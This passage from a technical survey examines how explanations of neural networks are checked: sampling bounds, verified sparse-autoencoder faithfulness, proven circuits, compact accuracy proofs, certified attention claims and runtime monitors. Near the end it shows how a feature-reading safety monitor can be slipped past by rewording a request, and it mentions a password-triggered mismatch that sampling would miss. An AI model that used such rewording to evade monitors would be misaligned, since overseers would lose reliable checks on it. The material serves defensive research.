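where ⊑ means "is at least as precise as". *Abstract interpretation, Hoare logic, and incorrectness logic for quantum programs* (2022) notes that this is equivalent to the usual soundness condition, F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)), as long as α always gives the most precise description.

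For example, let S contain only −5 and let F add 1. Applying F first gives −4, whose sign is <0. Abstracting first gives <0, and adding 1 to an unknown negative integer gives ≤0, since the integer might be −1. The sign rule is sound because ≤0 includes every value in <0, but the two results are not equal. If F multiplies by −1 instead, both orders give >0.

Program analysts call an analysis complete when the equality holds. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, describe completeness as a rare ideal that rules out false alarms. *Causal Abstraction* presents abstract interpretation as a special case of its own theory, using the same equation, but the equation holds only for complete analyses. The sign analysis of the remainder function, for example, is sound but doesn't satisfy it.

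A network that computes in an abstract domain must meet two conditions. The update equation, d(h′) = F#(d(h)), requires the network's updates to equal those given by the description, and soundness requires the description to contain all of the program's possible behaviors.

A description can match what the network computes without giving correct answers, and the reverse is also possible. An accurate account of CodeLlama-13B's faulty rule for "remove" matches the network but gives wrong answers about the boxes. A decoder that always returns "any sign" is sound for every program, but it describes nothing in the network.

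### What samples can support

Suppose a description agrees with the network on 3,000 independent random inputs. If the true mismatch rate is p, the probability of seeing no mismatch is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, n tests without a mismatch give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the mismatch rate.

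The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Suppose the network differs from the description only when the input contains a particular eight-letter password. A random string of eight letters would match it about once in 209 billion tries, so 3,000 samples would almost certainly not include it. Someone who knew the password could trigger the mismatch every time.

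The result of an intervention test also depends on which interventions are used. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer of a digit classifier and compared the smaller network with the original under interchange interventions. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%. Neither figure is the smaller network's true faithfulness, so a report of either should state which swaps it covers.

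The calculation also assumes that the experimenter chose the number of tests in advance. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good makes the bound too favourable. Asiaee provides intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks the results. In the test with a 10% swap rate, the more efficient version of these intervals established at least 90% agreement after 64 samples, while a simpler version needed 1,141.

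Asiaee acknowledges that better statistics cannot fix a poor measure. For example, Sutter and colleagues obtained 100% on random networks, and a very narrow interval around that figure would only confirm that their map worked.

### A bound for every input in a region

A verifier can bound the mismatch for a whole region of inputs instead of a sample. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff do this for two common tools for describing language models. A sparse autoencoder encodes a hidden state using thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the hidden state from them. A transcoder uses similar features to reproduce the output of a layer's feed-forward network. Researchers give each feature a label, such as "mould growth", based on the texts that activate it.

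Ladner and Althoff first examined whether the 20 most active features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, so keeping 10 of the 20 gives 10/30, or 0.33. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, and a major one is a rewrite of the sentence by a language model. The table gives averages over all layers.

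| Model | Autoencoder, minor | Autoencoder, major | Transcoder, minor | Transcoder, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

These figures make the features look less stable than they may be on real text. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff took the smallest box containing the hidden states of its paraphrases, then searched the box for the point with the least overlap. That point need not be the hidden state of any sentence. In their main example, a request to "culture a sample", four features related to biology drop out of the top eight. The search found this at a point in the box, not by running the model on the reworded request.

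Their measure of faithfulness, δ-equivalence, also applies to the whole box. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on a box if, for every hidden state H in the box, each component of the reconstruction SAE(H) is within δ of the same component of H. For a transcoder, the same limit applies to the difference between its output and the feed-forward network's. The verifier treats this difference as a single network and bounds it with zonotopes.

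For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the median proven error bound was below 1. The bounds were much larger in later layers. Loose verification does not fully explain the increase, because a search for actual hidden states with large errors also found larger errors in those layers.

The researchers then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of its possible errors over a region. The proven bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. But the gain depends on the size of the region. On very small boxes, where each component could change by only 0.01, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

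After the 90% improvement, the median bound was still about 50, although the median radius of the boxes was only 0.69. If the autoencoder were replaced with a fixed vector at the centre of the box, that vector would be within 0.69 of every hidden state in a typical box, yet it would have no features and provide no explanation of the network. A small δ on one region is therefore not enough to show that a description is informative. The same description has to work on many regions, which a single fixed vector could not do.

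The guarantee for individual features is weak too. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value in the box. Only two or three of the original 20 features met this condition.

The proofs also cover each layer separately. The box at layer 6 comes from hidden states recorded there, not from propagating a region through the earlier layers. To join the proofs, a verifier would have to show that each layer maps its box into the next layer's box. Ladner and Althoff report that their boxes at layer 6 of GPT-2 are about five times too small for this.

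The model changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases. A faithful description should probably change in those cases too, so unstable features may reflect an unstable model rather than a fault in the autoencoder. Measuring δ helps distinguish these explanations because it compares the autoencoder with the model at the same hidden state.

### When do two descriptions count as the same?

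Ladner and Althoff cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. But different descriptions of one network do not necessarily conflict. Renaming an automaton's states, or rotating the axes in the example with two tilted neurons, changes only how the computation is described. *Causal Abstraction* calls such a reversible change of variables a bijective translation. Every intervention on one version has an exact counterpart on the other. Sorting and counting are not related in this way, because a counting algorithm has no partly sorted list to intervene on.

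Sun and Toneva propose that two descriptions are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so their method makes variants of a network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then measures how well a linear map can convert one network's hidden states into another's.

To compare networks A and B, the method repeatedly checks whether A is closer to its own variant than to B, and does the same for B. If both networks implement the same algorithm, the answer should be "yes" about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

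Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 transformers, 100 for each of their six algorithms. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared GPT-2 models with the Pythia family on completing a sentence with the right name. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies also found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion.

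Whether two descriptions are equivalent also depends on the level of detail. If a description contains only an input and an output, every network with the same answers implements it, so sorting and counting become equivalent. Allowing any map between networks and descriptions has a similar effect, by Sutter and colleagues' theorem. A claim that two networks "do the same thing" therefore needs to specify the level of detail and the permitted maps. Sun and Toneva compare hidden states linearly, so their method might give a low score to two networks that encode the same algorithm in different nonlinear ways.

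### Testing for a sound record of uncertainty

None of these tests checks whether a network keeps track of everything that might be true. One could test this by writing programs that leave a fact unspecified, working out every state they could reach, and checking whether the decoded description covers all of those states.

For example, a program might set `x` to 3, then add 5 if a setting stored elsewhere is "add" and subtract 5 otherwise. `x` is then either 8 or −2. The model's input is the same text in both cases, so its hidden state is the same, and a single description has to cover both values. In the sign domain, ≠0 and "any sign" are sound, but >0 is not.

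Two changes to the text would show what kind of description the decoder has recovered. If the text states that the setting is "add", the description should narrow to >0, so a decoder that always returns "any sign" would fail. If the text instead states that the setting is "add" 99% of the time, a set of possible signs should stay the same, but a belief state should shift strongly towards 8.

The decoder must not do the analysis itself. One precaution is to train it on some operations, test it on others, and repeat the procedure with an untrained network. Patching would then test whether the model uses the description. Copying the relevant hidden state from a run on the program that leaves the setting open into a run on one that specifies it should make the model's prediction of `x` less certain. Copying in the other direction should make the prediction more certain.

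A single possible state outside the description disproves soundness. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the test covers only a sample of programs. The test is also harder to run if the open fact can take infinitely many values, such as any integer a user might type. A sound program analyser can produce a set of states that covers every case, but the set may include impossible states, so a description that misses part of it may still be sound.

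## Can a recovered mechanism be used to prove something about the original network?

A proof about a recovered description carries over to the network if the two are provably close enough. Researchers have proved such closeness for parts of small image classifiers, and have used a recovered mechanism to prove the accuracy of a one-layer transformer. In larger models, worst-case bounds on small errors grow quickly from layer to layer, and some results described as certified rest partly on sampling.

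### The transfer argument

Suppose a network gives two answers, A and B, the scores f_A and f_B, and a description of the network gives them g_A and g_B. If each of the network's scores is within δ of the description's, then

f_A − f_B ≥ (g_A − δ) − (g_B + δ) = (g_A − g_B) − 2δ.

So if the description prefers A to B by more than 2δ, the network prefers A too.

With δ = 0.3, the description's margin has to exceed 0.6. If it scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.3, the margin is 0.7. The network's score for A is then at least 1.7 and its score for B at most 1.6, so A wins. If the description scores B at 1.5, the margin is 0.5. The network could then score A at 1.7 and B at 1.8, so the argument doesn't prove that A wins, although it still may.

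Applying this argument to a whole region of inputs requires proving that the description's margin for A exceeds 2δ throughout the region, that the mismatch never exceeds δ there, and that the region covers every input the claim is about. Proofs of δ-equivalence for sparse autoencoders establish only the mismatch bound, one layer at a time. Identity tests for automata establish less, because they bound the total probability of a mismatch rather than its size on each input.

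The factor of 2 allows for the network scoring A too low and B too high at once. If both scores are always off in the same direction, a verifier can accept a smaller margin by bounding the error in f_A − f_B directly. If that error is at most 0.4, a margin of 0.5 is enough.

A verifier that can bound the mismatch for the whole network might also be able to prove the property without a description. Using a description is worthwhile if one mismatch bound supports many proofs, or if knowing the mechanism makes the proof shorter.

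### Circuits with a proven mismatch

A circuit is a part of a network thought to produce a particular behaviour. To test one, researchers keep its components running and fix all the others at constant values, often zero. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits whose scores provably stay within δ of the full network's for every input in a region. They attach a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs.

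Hadad and colleagues' search starts with the whole network and tries to remove each component in turn. A component stays out if the verifier can still prove the bound without it. They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs instead of proofs. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and image filters for the other datasets. The figures are averages over 100 circuits.

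| Dataset | Components, sampled search | Components, proved search | Sampled circuits within δ on the whole region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits stay within δ because the method rejects any removal it cannot verify. The more informative result is that the guarantee required only one to three extra components on average. Finding the proved circuits took much longer than the sampled search, which took less than half a second per circuit.

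Setting the removed components to zero can also mislead, because they may never all be zero in a real run. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second search for circuits that stay within δ whatever values the removed components take as the input varies over a region. Circuits found with the removed components set to zero passed this test only 38–58% of the time.

A search that removes one component at a time can stop while unnecessary components remain. Suppose a network's output is true when an odd number of its three components are true. The first component copies the input x₂, and the other two copy x₁. The other two cancel, so the first component alone gives the right output. But removing just one of those two breaks the circuit, so the search might keep all three components. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid.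 Requiring both kinds of guarantee at once ensures this property under certain conditions.

Each of these circuits is valid only near one small batch of images. It is also still a neural network, so someone has to work out what it computes or verify its behaviour before using the transfer argument to prove anything about the original network.

### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a recovered mechanism to reduce the work of proving something about the network itself. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward network, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They aimed to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

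In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4 on average, so if the input is 9, 9, 9, 10, the 10 gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. With 8s instead of 9s, it gets about 80%.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain calculation on a model's weights never overestimates the model's accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for a particular model, and the record's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Any case that the calculation cannot settle counts as a wrong answer.

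| Method | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second method takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input. It works because attention computes a weighted average. For example, a model is right on 7, 2, 9, 5 if it is right on all the simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 7, 7, 9, 5 and 2, 2, 9, 5.

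The shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by bounding parts of the calculation separately. This can lose relations between the parts, as interval analysis does on x − x. Suppose one part contributes y and another −y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always zero, but adding their separate lower bounds, 0 and −10, gives −10. The correction moves the average effect of y from one part to the other before bounding them, which gives the exact answer in this example. Gross and colleagues knew where to use the correction because they had worked out which parts of the model depend on which numbers.

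Proofs of similar length gave better bounds for models that matched the assumed mechanism more closely. A proved bound can therefore be used to score an explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) does this for networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as numbers added on a clock face. It converts its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs of accuracy, and argues that the earlier ones do not fully explain the networks. According to a later paper on compact proofs, the more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

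Judging explanations by proof length also counts against those that only list what a network does. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises earlier work on clock addition for describing a feed-forward layer this way, by running it on every input. The resulting table is accurate, but it is no shorter than the layer it describes and becomes infeasible to build when there are many inputs.

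### Small errors that add up

The mechanism in the number-comparing models is only approximate. Their attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. One simple pattern in the product is about 600 times stronger than the next, so keeping only this pattern introduces little error.

Simplifying each matrix before multiplying can further reduce the computation a proof requires, but it introduces errors. Nobody has a short explanation of why these errors don't reinforce one another, so the error bound has to cover the worst possible combination. Gross and colleagues found that this bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing about accuracy.

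Depth makes this worse. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives a theorem, checked in the proof assistant Lean, for a network whose blocks are replaced one by one with approximations. If the replacement for block i is always within εᵢ of the original, and block j can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor of Lⱼ, the final error is at most

the sum over all blocks i of εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ for all later blocks j).

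Suppose there are 12 blocks and each εᵢ is 0.01. If no block magnifies differences, the total error is at most 0.12. If each block can double them, the bound is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. If that were the bound on each output score, the transfer argument would need a margin of more than 80, even if the true error were tiny.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to automate compact proofs, which people otherwise have to write by hand for each model and task. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. At each layer, the proof adds the error inherited from earlier layers to the error caused by interactions between features. For example, if two features contribute 2 and −2 to a neuron, the ReLU of their sum is 0, but adding the ReLUs of the separate contributions gives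 2.

The resulting bounds are too loose to guarantee anything about a full model, though they are informative for single feed-forward layers. The paper reduces the interactions by training crosscoders so that one feature dominates each neuron on each input. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the dominant feature's average share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Raising the share to 92% increased the reconstruction error by about 25%.

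Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of how errors typically combine. These estimates would be much smaller than the bounds, but the result would no longer be a proof.

### Rebuilding the network instead

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* avoids some of these errors by changing the network until its mechanism is simple enough to verify exactly. The network's task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The paper starts with a model the size of GPT-2, removes layer normalisation, and replaces an attention head with a short program that selects positions by fixed rules. The final circuit has only three connections, which run from the word vectors through one feed-forward layer and the program to the output.

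A solver verified this circuit on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Running the circuit on those prompts would be enough to show whether it chooses the right mark on each, but the proof also establishes that the choice stays the same even if each component of the last hidden state changes by up to 0.01. The proof covers only the choice between the two marks, not the rest of the vocabulary.

Installing a program does not ensure that the network uses it. In a smaller model with about 8,000 parameters, retraining after the replacement restored the correct answers through other components that bypassed the program. For the larger model, the paper froze everything except the program's output weights so that training could not create a bypass.

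The paper states that the proof concerns the rebuilt model, not the original. Transferring it to the original would require a bound on the mismatch between the two. There is also some evidence that ordinary training does not produce small, exact circuits for this kind of task. On a similar task with brackets, small circuits were often nearly right but failed on new prompts, and the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

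### Proving claims about attention

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both compact proofs and provable circuit discovery currently work only on small models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply set-based analysis to larger ones, including GPT-2, by making narrower claims. They ask whether something observed about an attention head on one input also holds when every component of every word vector changes by up to ε. Their method addresses three questions:

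- **Top tokens:** does the head still give the most attention to the same token, or the same group of k tokens?
- **Evidence mass:** does the total attention on a chosen group of tokens stay above a threshold?
- **Entropy:** how much can the spread of the head's attention vary?

The analysis uses constrained polynomial zonotopes. Unlike ordinary zonotopes, these can include products and powers of the shared variables (each between −1 and 1), such as α₁α₂ or α₁². This suits attention, which multiplies queries by keys. If a query and a key both equal α, the zonotope represents their product as α², so it excludes the negative values that interval arithmetic would include.

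The constraints rule out impossible combinations. For example, attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose there are three weights, in the ranges 0.45–0.7, 0.2–0.46 and 0.15–0.35. The ranges alone would allow the second weight to be 0.46 while the first is 0.45. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.6, so the second is at most 0.4, and the first token always gets more attention than the second.

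To prove that one token scores highest, the analysis can skip the softmax, which never changes the order of the scores. It only has to show that every other token's score minus the top token's score is negative. In the simplest case, this difference is a quadratic polynomial in the shared variables, and Zhang and colleagues bound it term by term. For example, the terms of −1 + 0.3α + 0.5α² are at most −1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the difference is at most −0.2 and the other token always scores lower.

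### Two heads with the same label

Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, "duplicate-token heads", meaning they attend to an earlier copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. The table shows how often they could prove that each head's top token stays the same.

| | Head 0.1 | Head 0.10 |
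|---|---|---|
| Expected attention, unchanged input | 36 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Proved stable, ε = 0.0005 | 1.7% | 100% |
| Proved stable, ε = 0.001 | 0% | 95% |
| Proved stable, ε = 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

This difference is partly visible when one looks at single inputs, although Zhang and colleagues call it invisible there. Head 0.1 behaved as expected on only 36 of the 60 sentences before any change. However, those counts do not predict stability well. Head 0.6 behaved as expected on only 31 sentences, but at the smallest ε it was provably stable on 47% of all 60, far more than head 0.1.

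A proof can fail on a stable head if the bounds are too loose. The bounds seem fairly tight in this layer. In a separate test of all 12 heads at ε = 0.001, the method proved stability in 70.2% of cases, and an attack that searched for harmful changes failed in 72.7%. So at most 2.5% of the cases were stable but unproved.

The gap is much larger in later layers and bigger models. In GPT-2's second layer, the method certified 47.9% of cases at ε = 0.001, while 78.1% survived the attack. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), it certified 41.1% at ε = 0.0005, while 90.9% survived, and each sample took about 45 minutes. Doubling ε reduced the certified share to 13.5%. This test used only three samples, although each supplied many attention cases.

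The regions are also very small. In BERT-tiny, another model in the study, the two closest word vectors differ by 0.03 in the component where they differ most. An ε of 0.001 or 0.002 is at most 7% of that difference, so the region around a word contains no other word. The certificates cover only small numerical changes to a sentence's vectors and don't cover changes to its wording.

### What does "certified" mean here?

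In the first layer, a formula that bounds every case certifies a head's top token. For deeper layers, the method must also work out which hidden states can reach them. Passing sets of possible states through each layer in turn made the sets too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues instead approximate all the earlier layers with a linear function around the original input, then add a remainder to cover the error.

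The certificate is sound only if the remainder is large enough for every input in the region. Zhang and colleagues estimate the remainder by measuring how the network's slopes change at 30 sampled points, then multiplying the largest value by a safety factor of 1.5. The true maximum over the region could still be larger than this, so the estimate is not a proven bound.

Zhang and colleagues certified GPT-2's next-word predictions by estimating from samples how far the last hidden state could move, then multiplying the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5. An attack still changed two of the certified predictions. Raising the factor to 2 removed both failures but reduced the share of predictions certified at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

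They report no failures in 450 tests with the new factor, which covered 150 different inputs at three values of ε each. They had already used the 50 GPT-2 inputs among these to choose the factor. A search can also miss a harmful change. The result is useful evidence that failures are uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out.

Zhang and colleagues argue that soundness is preserved because a proven bound on the remainder is always available as a fallback, but a bound that was not used in the computation does not make the certificates sound. On a small four-layer model, the sampled remainder they used was at most 1.33% of the only proven bound, which is therefore at least 75 times larger. They interpret this gap as a sign that sampling is safe, when it actually shows how far their certificates are from using a proven bound. In one case, the sampled remainder was 0.22 and the proven bound was 249,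 and with 249 the method would probably certify very little.

Some results are inconsistent even in the first layer. A successful attack is a counterexample, so a sound method cannot certify a larger share of cases than survive attack. Yet for the evidence-mass question in GPT-2's first layer at ε = 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of the 480 cases, while only 44.8% survived. Unless the two figures measure different things, at least 40% of the cases were falsely certified. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks succeeded on certified cases here, but they count the higher figure as an advantage of their method and state elsewhere that no certificate was unsound. The top-token results for this layer are not affected, so the comparison of heads 0.1 and 0.10 still stands.

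Andric's *BlockCert* uses "certificate" in a weaker sense, for a record of errors measured on a fixed set of prompts. Anyone can recompute these errors, but Andric says the records are not guarantees for other inputs. In the experiments, the replacement blocks are copies of the original weights run by different software, so their small errors do not show that a simpler description would match as well.

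### Monitors that can abstain

A recovered mechanism can also be useful without a proof that covers every input in advance. A monitor checks each run as it happens and makes the system abstain or ask a person when something looks wrong.

Suppose a model checker has proved that an automaton extracted from an email recogniser never accepts a string without an @ sign. If a system accepts an address only when the network and the automaton both accept it, the system can never accept one without an @ sign either. The system compares the two on every input and abstains when they disagree, so a poor description of the network causes more abstentions but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The program recovered for balanced brackets matched its model on 99% of test strings, so a system that required them to agree would abstain on about 1% of similar strings. This approach needs a description that can do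 the whole task, and nobody has one for a general language model.

Some monitors give one of three verdicts on a run that is still in progress. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. For example, suppose an assistant must ask for permission before it sends its first email. The verdict is "unknown" until the assistant either asks for permission, which makes it "true", or sends an email without having asked, which makes it "false".

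An extracted state machine could settle some of these unknowns earlier by ruling out continuations that the network would never produce. It might show that the assistant always asks for permission first from its current state. But this verdict would be wrong if the machine did not match the network, so it would need a bound on the mismatch between them. A cautious system would wait for permission when the verdict is "unknown".

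A monitor can also check coverage. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network's last few layers behave correctly whenever the hidden state lies in a certain box. The monitor checks whether the current hidden state is in the box and abstains if it is not, so nobody has to prove which inputs lead there. Choosing the box is difficult because a small one causes many abstentions and a large one may be impossible to verify.

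A monitor that relies on a decoded "unknown" has no such guarantee. If its probe for "neither" statements actually detects unfamiliar names, the monitor will abstain on true statements about obscure places and miss gaps in the model's knowledge of familiar places.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a similar risk for a monitor that reads a sparse autoencoder's features. In its "culture a sample" example, the monitor would block the request while the biology features are active but allow it once workplace-culture features replace them. The paper adds that even a faithful set of features may be incomplete, and the monitor cannot report a danger that no feature represents.

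The example doesn't show how often such a monitor would fail. A useful test would have to measure both missed errors and false alarms. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and a monitor catches 95% of these errors but also flags 2% of good answers. In 100,000 answers, it would catch 95 errors, miss 5, and raise 1,998 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 22 would be real.
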